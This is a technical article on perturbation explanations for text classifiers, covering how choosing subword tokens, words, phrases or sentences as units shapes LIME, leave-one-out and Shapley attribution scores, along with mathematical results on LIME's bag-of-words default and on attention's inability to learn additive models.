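# Choosing text units for perturbation explanations of language classifiers: subword tokens, words, phrases and sentences

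## Removable text units and how a local explanation is fitted

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. For a movie review, it might return 0.93 for "positive" and 0.07 for "negative". Other classifiers separate spam from ordinary mail, or sort hospital notes by the patient's length of stay. Most current classifiers are transformers, neural networks that build a representation of each piece of a text from all the other pieces and their order. They have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading these why a particular review received 0.93.

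To produce a perturbation explanation, an analyst, or usually a program, removes parts of the text, runs the classifier on what remains, and gives each part an attribution score, a number for its effect on the output. This requires running the classifier many times but doesn't require access to its parameters. The resulting explanation is local because it concerns a single prediction, whereas a global explanation describes a model's behavior over a whole dataset.

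The units of a perturbation explanation are the pieces of text that it removes or keeps whole. A unit may be part of a word, a word, a phrase or a sentence, and a word that occurs twice may count as one unit or two. Someone has to choose the units before any text is removed, and this choice determines which altered texts the classifier receives and therefore which effects the scores can reflect.

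### What explanations of single predictions are for

A short list of scored words can reveal that a classifier with high test accuracy relies on words unrelated to its task. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. The explanation of its prediction for one post gave large scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

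Word removal for document classifiers is older than this work. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, studied classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. They defined an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the predicted class, with no smaller subset being enough to change it. In one of their examples, removing six words moves a page out of the "adult" class. One of the six is "welcome", which makes sense because such sites often open with a welcome and a request to confirm the visitor's age.

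The classifiers in that study represented a document as a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not the order. Each word was one input variable, and deleting every occurrence of the word set that variable to zero. The explanation and the model therefore used the same units. This is not true of a transformer, because its input is an ordered sequence in which the same word can have different effects in different places.

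Many methods have followed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brought 26 of them into one framework and described each by three choices: how it removes features, which model behavior it analyzes, and how it summarizes the features' influence. The framework starts from a given list of features, such as age and blood pressure in a table of patient data, but a text doesn't come with such a list.

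### How LIME fits an explanation to one text

The best-known procedure is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the newsgroup study. Its steps are easiest to follow on a small example:

> The script is not good. The camerawork is good.

LIME first splits the text into units. According to the LIME software documentation, the default rule splits at any character other than a letter, digit or underscore. This removes punctuation and splits a word such as "don't" into "don" and "t". By default, LIME then merges repeated words into one unit, so the nine words in the example become six units: "the", "script", "is", "not", "good" and "camerawork".

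Each altered version of the text is represented by a presence vector, a list of ones and zeros that shows which units remain. With the units in the order just given, the original review is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) represents the review without "not", which reads "The script is good. The camerawork is good."

LIME draws such vectors at random, using a procedure that *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes in detail. The program first picks how many words to remove, with every number from one to the total equally likely, and then randomly picks which ones. In the example, it removes an average of 3.5 of the six words, so many of the altered texts are fragments, such as "script not. camerawork." The program repeats this 5,000 times by default, rebuilds the text for each vector, and records the classifier's probability for the class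 being explained.

Next, each altered text receives a weight based on its closeness to the original. LIME measures closeness between presence vectors, so, as Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight depends only on the number of units removed. With the default setting, the weight in the example is about 0.94 with one unit removed, 0.50 with three and 0.06 with five. Dropping "the" and dropping "not" therefore count as equally small changes, although only dropping "not" reverses a verdict.

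The last step fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the classifier on these altered texts. LIME uses a linear one,

$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_d z_d,$$

where *d* is the number of units and each *z* is the one or zero that marks a unit as present or absent. The program chooses the coefficients *w* so that the weighted squared differences between the surrogate's values and the classifier's probabilities are as small as possible, with a mild penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the attribution scores. If "not" ends up with −0.3, then in the surrogate its presence lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.3, whatever else is in the text. The software shows at most ten units unless the user asks for more.

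The surrogate may fit the classifier poorly. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches the classifier's behavior, and the LIME software reports a measure of fit with every explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues named two reasons a surrogate can fail. The classifier may be so non-linear, even close to the original text, that no linear formula can approximate it well. The units may also be unable to represent what matters to the prediction. Their example is an image model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of present and absent image patches can explain. Word order poses a similar problem in text because a presence vector over distinct words doesn't record it.

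### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Scores do not have to come from a surrogate. The plainest alternative is leave-one-out, which removes one unit at a time from the full text and takes the difference:

$$\text{score}(i) = f(\text{all units}) - f(\text{all units except } i).$$

Here *f* is the classifier's output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied a version of this to sentiment classifiers, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning the classifier did better without them. In the unfavorable review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90.

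The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. For a text, imagine adding the units one by one to an empty input and noting how much the output changes when unit *i* arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, give it in its usual form:

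$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

*D* is the set of all units, and *S* is any group of units from *D* that excludes *i*. The fraction is the share of orderings of *D* in which the units before *i* are exactly those in *S*.

The methods can disagree even on a text of two units. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.9 for "good", 0.3 for "not" and 0.1 for "not good".

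Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and "good" a score of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. According to these scores, "good" makes the text slightly more negative, which is true as long as "not" comes before it.

The Shapley value averages each word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Not" changes the output by −0.2 when it comes first and by −0.8 when it comes second, so its value is −0.5. "Good" changes it by +0.4 when it comes first and by −0.2 when it comes second, so its value is +0.1, whereas its leave-one-out score was negative. The two Shapley values add up to −0.4, the change in output from the empty text (0.5) to "not good" (0.1). The leave-one-out scores add up to −1.0, which does not equal that change.

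A linear surrogate fitted to the same four texts with equal weights also gives −0.5 and +0.1, but it misses the classifier's output by 0.15 on each text. This error comes from the interaction between the words, the part of the effect that belongs to "not good" as a pair and that adding two separate scores cannot represent. Treating "not good" as a single unit would give it a score of −0.4 and leave no error, but would not show which word was responsible.

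With more than two units, an equally weighted surrogate and the Shapley value generally differ. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that only one solution within a broad class of additive scores has a certain set of desirable properties, and their SHAP framework builds on that solution. Its Kernel SHAP variant keeps LIME's procedure but sets the sampling, weights and penalty so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. The number of classifier runs needed to compute Shapley values exactly grows exponentially with the number of units, whereas leave-one-out needs one run per unit plus one for the full text.

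### One review, seven ways to cut it

Common units range from single characters to paragraphs. A subword token is a piece from the model's own vocabulary, often shorter than a word. A word type is a distinct word, counted once however often it occurs, and a word position is one occurrence of a word. The table shows the example review divided at each level, assuming a vocabulary that splits "camerawork" in two and treats each period as a token. It omits the technical tokens that many models add at the beginning and end.

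| Unit | Pieces of the review | Units | Possible presence vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | T, h, e, space, s, c, r … | 47 | about 141 trillion |
| Subword token | The / script / is / not / good / . / The / camera / work / is / good / . | 12 | 4,096 |
| Word position | The / script / is / not / good / The / camerawork / is / good | 9 | 512 |
| Word type | the / script / is / not / good / camerawork | 6 | 64 |
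| Phrase | The script / is not good / The camerawork / is good | 4 | 16 |
| Sentence | The script is not good. / The camerawork is good. | 2 | 4 |
| Paragraph | the whole review | 1 | 2 |

Each additional unit doubles the number of presence vectors, because every combination of the other units can occur with or without it. The count includes the full text and the empty text.

The rows also differ in the texts they can produce. Removal by word position can delete the second "good" and leave "The script is not good. The camerawork is." No vector over word types can produce that text, because both occurrences of "good" are removed together. The word therefore gets only one score, although it is part of a complaint in one sentence and of praise in the other. At the phrase level, "is not good" and "is good" get separate scores, but the explanation no longer shows the contribution of "not". At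 the sentence level, any removal that doesn't empty the text leaves a complete sentence.

Language models process text as subword tokens, but these are awkward units for a reader. Miglani and colleagues mention a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, that divides "spending" into "sp" and "ending". A score for "ending" then refers to something that is not a word in the sentence, and a score for the whole word requires a rule for combining its pieces. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, describe a software library that lets the user choose between tokens, words and sentences. It uses words by default because subword tokens can be difficult to interpret.

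Units do not have to follow any of these levels strictly. Captum, the library that Miglani and colleagues describe, accepts any grouping the user defines. In their example, "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer", they treat "Palm Coast" as one unit because changing "Palm" alone would produce a city that does not exist in Florida. They suggest that the city and state might also form a single unit because they are closely correlated.

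### Deletion and masking

An explanation method can remove a unit by deleting or masking it. Deletion closes the gap, so the example without its first "good" begins "The script is not." Masking puts a placeholder in the unit's place. LIME deletes word types, but when the user switches to word positions, it substitutes the made-up word UNKWORDZ. A comparison of the two settings therefore changes both the unit and the removal method.

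Deleting text from a transformer's input removes information and also moves the later tokens up, so tokens that stood apart become neighbors. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) illustrates the effect with attention, the weight a transformer gives one token when it computes the representation of another. In one sentence, deleting "is" raised the attention between two of the remaining tokens to 0.12, while replacing "is" with the model's unknown-word token raised it only to 0.08. A single sentence is weak evidence of the effect's size, but the mechanism is general in models that encode position.

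Using a mask token as a placeholder also causes problems, because many transformers learn during training to fill it with a word that fits the context. The same paper argues that this lowers scores because the network partly restores the removed text. The stage at which a word is masked also matters. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared deleting a word with masking it after a language model had processed the sentence. The two methods agreed moderately on sentiment intensity but only weakly on class probabilities. After processing, the representations of the other words contain information about the masked word. Deletion also shifted the word positions, so the experiment cannot attribute the disagreement to a single cause.

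Both deletion and masking tend to produce out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike what the classifier was trained on. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) show why this matters with a thought experiment in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose a classifier is trained on the single words of a sentiment dictionary, and its predictions are then explained by masking. Every altered input is the same lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The classifier's output for that token depends largely on design settings and random starting values, yet every score is measured against it. Hase and colleagues propose adding heavily masked copies of the texts to the training data, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. Because this changes how the classifier is trained, it can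 help someone who is still building a classifier but cannot be used to explain one already in use.

Other remedies don't change the classifier. Masked inputs tend to drift toward one class whichever features were masked, and Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct for this with a small adjustment to the classifier's outputs. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object to altered texts such as "movie bad", made from "The movie was bad", and have a language model fill the gaps with fluent wording. But the new word also affects the classifier's output, so the score for "bad" measures its effect relative to the word that replaced it.

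### Fine units and coarse units

Small units locate an effect more precisely. If a classifier responds to "not", a score for the word can show it, while a score for a five-word sentence shows only that the effect is somewhere in the sentence. But smaller units also increase the number of possible texts and the damage to each one. A review with 150 distinct words has more than 10<sup>45</sup> presence vectors, of which LIME's 5,000 samples cover practically none. The same review divided into ten sentences has 1,024, few enough for a program to try them all. Sparse coverage does little harm when the units act independently, because a linear surrogate then has only one coefficient per unit to estimate. It matters more when the effect of one word depends on several others. Coarse-to-fine methods, which score large units first and subdivide the influential ones, are meant to avoid some of these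 problems.

Large units also keep together words that form a meaning together. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, choose the sentence because it expresses a complete thought, and they consider single tokens noisy and ambiguous. Their argument concerns what people can interpret, and a classifier may still respond to one word in the sentence and ignore the rest.

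The damage from small units is easy to see in medical text. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a transformer on 467 hospital discharge summaries to predict long stays and ran LIME on an invented note. LIME removed single tokens, which broke up terms such as "chronic kidney disease". One altered note began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes" and still received a probability of 0.778 for a long stay. In total, 86 of the 500 altered notes scored above 0.75.

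Miok and colleagues take this as a basic flaw in the method, but the numbers could also be consistent with an accurate explanation. A classifier that relies on a few words would remain confident as long as those words survived, and an explanation that showed this would be accurate. The paper gives no score for the intact note, so it is unclear how far the fragments' scores departed from it. One has to hold the classifier fixed and vary the text unit to distinguish a classifier that ignores grammar from an explanation distorted by broken text.

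## Mathematical results on deleting every occurrence of a word

LIME's bow setting, short for "bag of words", determines whether it perturbs text by word type or by word position. The default, bow=True, deletes every occurrence of a word together. With bow=False, LIME masks occurrences individually with UNKWORDZ, so a word can matter at its first appearance but not at its second. According to the LIME documentation, users should choose bow=False only if the classifier uses word order, for example through pairs of adjacent words, or if the units are single characters.

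Transformers meet that condition, but LIME applies the default to any classifier unless the user changes it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) also names bow=False as the option for a classifier that uses word positions. The paper's own theorem about LIME assumes that no token repeats.

### Defaults in other tools

Several other packages reimplement LIME or build on it, and their defaults differ. The R version follows the Python original, with keep_word_position set to FALSE by default in *R/character.R*. Setting it to TRUE attaches a position to every word, so two occurrences of "good" count as different words.

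DIANNA, a library that wraps the Python software, has the opposite default. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* sets bow=False and splits the text with the model's own tokenizer, so each unit is a single occurrence of a token. The source code of ferret, a library for explaining transformers, also fixes bow=False. The library passes LIME a string of token numbers and then replaces each UNKWORDZ with the model's mask token. By default, it draws as many samples as the square of the number of tokens, up to a limit of 5,000, which applies to any text of 71 tokens or more.

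In the source code of ELI5, a Python library for inspecting classifiers, about 70% of the altered texts come from a sampler that removes single occurrences of a word and 30% from one that removes all occurrences. The default surrogate model has no separate coefficient for each position. Its inputs are the counts of each word and of each pair of adjacent words, so removing one "good" out of three lowers the count for "good" from 3 to 2. The position_dependent setting gives every occurrence its own coefficient, but the results can be noisier and may require more samples.

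| Tool | What it removes by default | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (Python) | All occurrences of a word | Each distinct word |
| *R/character.R* | All occurrences of a word | Each distinct word |
| ELI5 | Single occurrences in about 70% of samples, all occurrences in 30% | Each distinct word and each pair of adjacent words |
| DIANNA | Single occurrences | Each token position |
| ferret | Single occurrences | Each token position |

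Two analysts who report "LIME scores" for the same text and classifier may therefore have measured different things. A published explanation is hard to interpret without the name of the package and the value of this setting.

### How much text the samples lose

The theorems of Mardaoui and Garreau describe LIME with bow=True. Let *d* be the number of distinct words in the text and *s* the number that LIME removes. Every *s* from 1 to *d* is equally likely, so LIME removes (*d* + 1)/2 distinct words on average, or about half.

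The same rule determines how often particular words survive together. The probability that *p* given words all remain is

$$\frac{d-p}{(p+1)\,d},$$

which is close to 1/(*p* + 1) in a long text. A single word survives in about half of the samples, two words in a third, and all five words of a five-word phrase in a sixth, provided that the words are distinct. If the program tossed a coin for each word instead, the whole phrase would survive only once in 32 samples. It survives more often under LIME because some samples lose very few words.

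The weight of each sample comes from the cosine distance, a measure based on the angle between two vectors, from its presence vector to the vector of all ones. With *s* of the *d* words missing, this distance is 1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*), and the weight is

$$\psi\!\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth *ν* controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the software because the code multiplies distances by 100. The weighting favors milder changes, lowering the average share of missing words in a long text from 50% to about 30%. That is still a lot of missing words for a classifier that depends on grammar.

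The formula contains *s* and *d* but not the number of times each word occurs, so deleting a word that occurs ten times counts as the same amount of change as deleting one that occurs once. Consider a text of 200 words, 100 of them distinct, in which the ten most common words fill 80 positions. Deleting those ten words removes 40% of the text, while deleting ten words that each occur once removes 5%, yet both samples receive a weight of 0.98. With word positions as units, the first sample would have a weight of 0.67 and the second would have one above 0.99.

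This matters most for common function words such as "the", "not" and "of", which make up a large share of most texts. A sample without them can be far from normal English even though LIME treats it as close to the original.

### What the scores converge to

With more and more samples, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and the bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau derived these values exactly. The general formula is long, but it simplifies when the bandwidth is wide, so that all samples have nearly equal weight, and the text has many distinct words:

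$$\beta_j \approx 3\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid w_j\in x\right]-\frac{3}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid w_k\in x\right].$$

Here *β<sub>j</sub>* is the score of word *j*, *x* is a randomly altered text, and *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output for it. The first expectation is the average output over altered texts that still contain word *j*. The second term averages this quantity over every word in the text. A word scores highly if the output tends to be higher when that word is present than when another typical word is present.

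A simple rule shows why the factor is 3. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if "good" occurs in the text and 0 otherwise. The average output is 1 among altered texts that keep "good". Another word, such as "script", remains in half of all altered texts, and both words remain in a third, so the average output among texts that keep "script" is 2/3. The score of "good" is then 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and the score of "script" is 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that these two values are exact at any bandwidth for rules that depend on one word.

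Some rules require several words at once. If the output is 1 only when all *p* words of a list are present, the same approximation gives each of them a score of

$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)},$$

and every other word a score near zero. This comes to 0.5 each for two words and 0.3 each for three. The three scores add up to 0.9 although the output is 1, so LIME scores, unlike Shapley values, need not add up to the change they explain.

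Lopardo and Garreau (2022) point out in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* that LIME gives equal scores to all words in such a rule, however often each one occurs. This suits a classifier that only checks whether a word is present.

The limiting scores are also linear in the classifier, so if one classifier's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs. One can therefore explain a complicated model through its parts, such as the decision trees whose outputs a random forest averages.

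One of the examples in the analysis is a rule that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Writing *z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub> and *z*<sub>3</sub> for the presence of the three words, the rule is

$$z_1+z_2z_3-z_1z_2z_3.$$

Adding the known scores for each term gives the score for each word. "Food" gets 1 from the first term and loses 0.3 through the last, for a total of 0.7. "About" and "everything" each get 0.5 from the second term and lose 0.3, for a total of 0.2. These numbers hold for a wide bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review at the default bandwidth. The scores were close to the exact predictions, and "food" again scored highest.

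### Linear classifiers and the factor 1.36

Many older text classifiers give each word a value for its frequency and rarity, multiply that value by a learned weight, and add up the results. The usual measure is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyze, the value of word *j* is

$$\phi_j=\frac{m_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2v_k^2}},$$

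where *m<sub>j</sub>* is the number of times the word occurs in the text and *v<sub>j</sub>* is larger for words that few documents contain. The denominator scales the whole list of values to length 1. For a linear classifier that multiplies each value by a weight *λ<sub>j</sub>*, the limiting score is approximately

$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j.$$

The word contributes exactly *λ<sub>j</sub>φ<sub>j</sub>* to the classifier's output, so LIME ranks the words correctly but inflates every score by 36%.

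The inflation occurs because deleting words shrinks the denominator, which raises the values of the words that remain. In samples that keep word *j*, its value averages about 1.22 times the original. In samples that also keep another given word, fewer words tend to be missing, so the factor is about 1.15. Two thirds of the samples that keep the other word also keep word *j*, so the score formula gives 3 × 1.22 − 3 × (2/3) × 1.15 = 1.36.

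Frequency affects the score here because *m<sub>j</sub>* is part of the TF-IDF value. A word type's score can thus reflect how often the word occurs when the classifier counts occurrences, but not when it checks only for presence. Deleting all occurrences together gives a sensible score for both kinds of classifier.

The derivation assumes a wide bandwidth, many distinct words and no single word that dominates the denominator. In experiments with randomly chosen weights on a review of 29 distinct words, the approximation fitted LIME's output well at the default bandwidth but gave values that were too large at a bandwidth of 0.05.

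Changing the bandwidth can reverse the sign of a word's score. In one example, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth near 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2, with the same text and classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. They also could not prove that LIME always gives a score of zero to a word the classifier ignores, although the equivalent property does hold for tabular data.

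### What bag-of-words removal cannot detect

If two classifiers give the same outputs for every text that the deletions can produce, their limiting scores are identical, however much the classifiers differ on other texts.

Suppose a review contains "good" once in its first sentence and once in its last. One classifier returns 1 if "good" is in the first sentence, and another returns 1 if it is in the last. When LIME deletes by word type, each sample contains both occurrences or neither, so the two classifiers give the same output for every sample. LIME assigns "good" a score of 1 in each case, and the explanations don't show that the classifiers depend on different occurrences.

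The usual fidelity check doesn't detect this problem because it compares the surrogate with the classifier on the same kind of altered text the surrogate was fitted on. In this example, the surrogate fits perfectly. The tutorial for ELI5's *TextExplainer* warns more generally that a fit can look good because the samples are too uniform to expose the error.

The tutorial includes two failed explanations, and the fit measure clearly reveals only the first. The first classifier assigns a post to the medical class if the text's length is odd or if the word "medication" occurs. The explanation includes "medication" but not the length rule, and the surrogate agrees with the classifier on only 79% of held-out samples, weighted by their similarity to the original. The second classifier relies on sequences of four or five characters, but the samples are made by removing whole words. Agreement is 92%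 and the highlighted words look plausible, although the classifier doesn't use words as features.

More general sampling requires more samples. By the tutorial's estimate, a few hundred can be enough when the classifier ignores word position, while character-level explanations may take hundreds of thousands.

### The bound on the number of samples

All the limiting values assume a large number of samples, and Mardaoui and Garreau also proved how many are certain to be enough. Leaving out numerical constants, the number *n* must be at least of the order of

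$$\max\left\{M^2d^9e^{10/\nu^2},\;Md^5e^{5/\nu^2}\right\}\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

*M* is a ceiling on the size of the classifier's output, and is 1 when the output is a probability. *ε* is the tolerated error in the list of scores, and *η* is the tolerated probability of a larger error. The bound grows as the ninth power of *d*, the number of distinct words, so doubling *d* multiplies the bound by more than 500.

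This condition is sufficient, but LIME can need far fewer samples. At the default bandwidth, the factor *e*<sup>10/*ν*²</sup> alone exceeds 10<sup>69</sup>, yet 5,000 samples were enough for scores close to the predicted ones in the experiments on Yelp reviews. The gap arises because the proof combines worst-case estimates from several steps. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that one of these estimates is too high by a factor of √*d*. Removing that factor would reduce the ninth power to a seventh. They also saw no visible loss of accuracy on a review with a larger vocabulary.

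Long documents can still require more than LIME's default of 5,000 samples. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, ran LIME on cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens, removing individual occurrences of a word instead of all of them together. With 5,000 samples, the explanation of the same report changed from run to run. After repeated runs on hundreds of reports, they estimated that stable results needed at least about 50,000 samples, which raised the computing time from seconds to minutes per report. That is ten times the default, whereas the theoretical bound grows by a factor of at least 10<sup>18</sup> from 30 units to 3,000.

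### A word that occurs three times

Repeated words can receive very different scores even when the classifier ignores word order. Suppose again that a classifier returns 1 if "good" occurs at all, and that the review contains the word three times.

Deleting by word type removes all three occurrences and lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the word receives the full score of 1.

Leave-one-out by position removes one occurrence of "good" and keeps the other two, so the output stays at 1 and each occurrence gets a score of 0. An analyst who looked only at these scores would conclude that "good" has no influence on the prediction, even though the prediction depends only on that word.

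In the Shapley value by position, the first "good" added changes the output from 0 to 1, and the other two change nothing. Each of the three comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each receives 1/3.

LIME with bow=False produces yet another result. The formulas above apply to positions as well as word types, as long as the placeholder doesn't affect the classifier's output. With a wide bandwidth and a long text, each of *m* occurrences gets 6/((*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)), which is 0.3 for three occurrences. The table shows how quickly the methods' results diverge as the word becomes more frequent.

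| Method | Score with one occurrence | Score of each of three | Score of each of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by word type (one score for the word) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out by position | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value by position | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| LIME by position, wide bandwidth | 1 | 0.30 | 0.045 |

The ten Shapley values still add up to 1, so their sum recovers the word's full effect. The ten LIME scores add up to only 0.45, so position-wise LIME can make a decisive word seem less important just because the writer repeated it.

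Anchors, another method that removes single positions, has a similar weakness. It looks for a short list of words such that keeping them in place preserves the prediction in at least 95% of altered texts. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of the method, defines this list by word position, so each occurrence of a repeated word counts separately. Lopardo and Garreau tested Anchors on a rule that requires both "very" and "good". Anchors returned both words when the text contained "very" four times, but omitted "very" when they added a fifth occurrence.

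Anchors removes each word outside the list with probability 1/2. If only "good" is on the list, at least one of four "very"s remains in 93.75% of the samples, just below the threshold. With five, the figure is 96.9%, so "good" alone is enough, even though the classifier requires "very" in both cases.

### Two occurrences with opposite effects

In the second example, deletion by word type is the misleading treatment. Suppose the classifier outputs a numerical score, and one occurrence of a word raises it by 1 while another lowers it by 1. The two occurrences of "good" in the review of the script and the camerawork could have these effects.

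Deleting both occurrences changes the output by +1 − 1 = 0, so the word gets a score of 0, the same as a word that the classifier ignores. Scoring each position separately gives +1 and −1, and leave-one-out, the Shapley value and a linear surrogate all agree on those numbers because the two effects add. Whenever effects add, the score by word type is the sum of the scores by position, so effects of +3 and −1 would appear as a single +2.

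ELI5's mixed sampling falls between the two. The samples that remove one occurrence of "good" at a time contain both effects, +1 and −1. If word counts were the only inputs, a single coefficient for "good" could not represent both, so the surrogate would fit badly and the reported fit would show it. The default inputs also include pairs of adjacent words, so the surrogate can treat "not good" and "is good" differently.

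How often such cancellation happens depends on the texts. Dhaubhadel and colleagues used a gradient-based method to score every word occurrence in thousands of pathology reports, then added up the scores for each word. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. They considered adding absolute values to prevent cancellation, but found that the occurrences of a word within one report generally had the same sign. They don't report how often the signs differed. Cancellation is also less likely in pathology reports because a term such as "adenocarcinoma" tends to point toward the same diagnosis wherever it occurs. Mixed signs are more plausible in reviews, where "good" may follow "not" in one sentence and "very" in the next.

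### Choosing between word types and word positions

In LIME's documentation, whether to delete all occurrences of a word together or separately depends on whether the classifier uses word order. If the classifier ignores order, deleting them together is sound because the occurrences are interchangeable. Separate scores for them can differ only through sampling noise, and the larger number of units makes the scores harder to estimate.

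For a classifier that uses word order, the choice between deleting every occurrence of a word and deleting one at a time also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Deleting every occurrence tests whether the prediction would change if the text never contained the word. An auditor who suspects that a hospital classifier relies on a patient's sex needs this test, because a single remaining "woman" would still reveal the patient's sex. Deleting one occurrence at a time could give each occurrence a score of zero even when the classifier relies heavily on the word.

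Removing words by position shows which occurrence matters, for example whether a classifier responded to a word of praise in the first paragraph of a review or to the same word in the last. When occurrences can substitute for each other, the Shapley value is safer than leave-one-out because it divides the credit among them, whereas leave-one-out gives them none.

An analyst can also combine the two by scoring the positions one at a time, then removing all occurrences of each repeated word at once, using the same placeholder. This takes only one more run of the classifier per repeated word. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the single effects, the occurrences are redundant. If the joint effect is near zero while the single effects are large, their effects cancel.

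## Mathematical results on additive word scores for transformers

Adding up attribution scores predicts a classifier's output well only if each unit contributes about the same amount whatever else remains in the text. Transformers don't easily meet this condition because their central operation, attention, takes averages instead of sums.

### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. To update one token, an attention head computes two things for every token in the text: a value vector *v*, which holds the information that the token can pass on, and a relevance score *s*. It converts the scores into weights and outputs the weighted average of the value vectors:

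$$\text{output}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights always add up to 1. Three equally relevant tokens get a weight of 1/3 each, and adding a fourth equally relevant token lowers each weight to 1/4. Adding or deleting one token therefore changes the weights of all the others.

The rest of the layer combines this average with the token's previous representation and passes the result through a small neural network. After the last layer, the classifier computes its prediction from the representation of a single token, usually a special start token in BERT and the last token in GPT-2.

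### The proof with repeated tokens

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a transformer without positional embeddings cannot compute a sum of token weights. Positional embeddings are the numbers that tell a transformer where each token stands. The output in the proof is the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2 for 0.88. An additive model of it has the form

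$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(t_i),$$

where *b* is a constant and the weight of a token may depend on its position *i*.

The proof compares texts that repeat one token, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect". Without positional embeddings, all copies start with the same representation, so they have the same value vector *v* and relevance score. Each of *k* copies gets a weight of 1/*k*, and the head outputs *k* × (1/*k*) × *v* = *v* for any *k*. The token's own previous representation doesn't depend on *k* either. Every copy therefore has the same representation after the layer, regardless of the text's length, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

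The log odds are thus the same for one "perfect" as for ten. In an additive model, each extra copy would add its weight to the log odds. A transformer can therefore match an additive model only if its output is constant or depends on the first token alone. This also holds for multiple attention heads, because each head averages identical vectors. The proof also covers models such as GPT-2, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

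*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) similarly argues that writing a whole text twice leaves every average unchanged, so a transformer layer without positional embeddings can detect the share of "good" words but not their number. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives 10 and 1100 as an example of two sequences that such a model cannot tell apart.

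Most classifiers in use differ from the model in the proof. Positional embeddings give each copy of a token a different representation, as *Know Your Limits* (2025) notes for Llama-style models. A special start token also lets the output depend on the number of copies. If the start token gets the same attention weight as each word, *k* copies of "perfect" have a combined weight of *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 1/2 for one copy, 2/3 for two and 10/11 for ten. *Contextual Counting* (2024) describes a trained transformer without positional embeddings that uses its start token to make its output depend on the number of repeats. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) constructs one that uses a start token to compute 1/(*i* + 1) at position *i*, from which later steps can recover the length.

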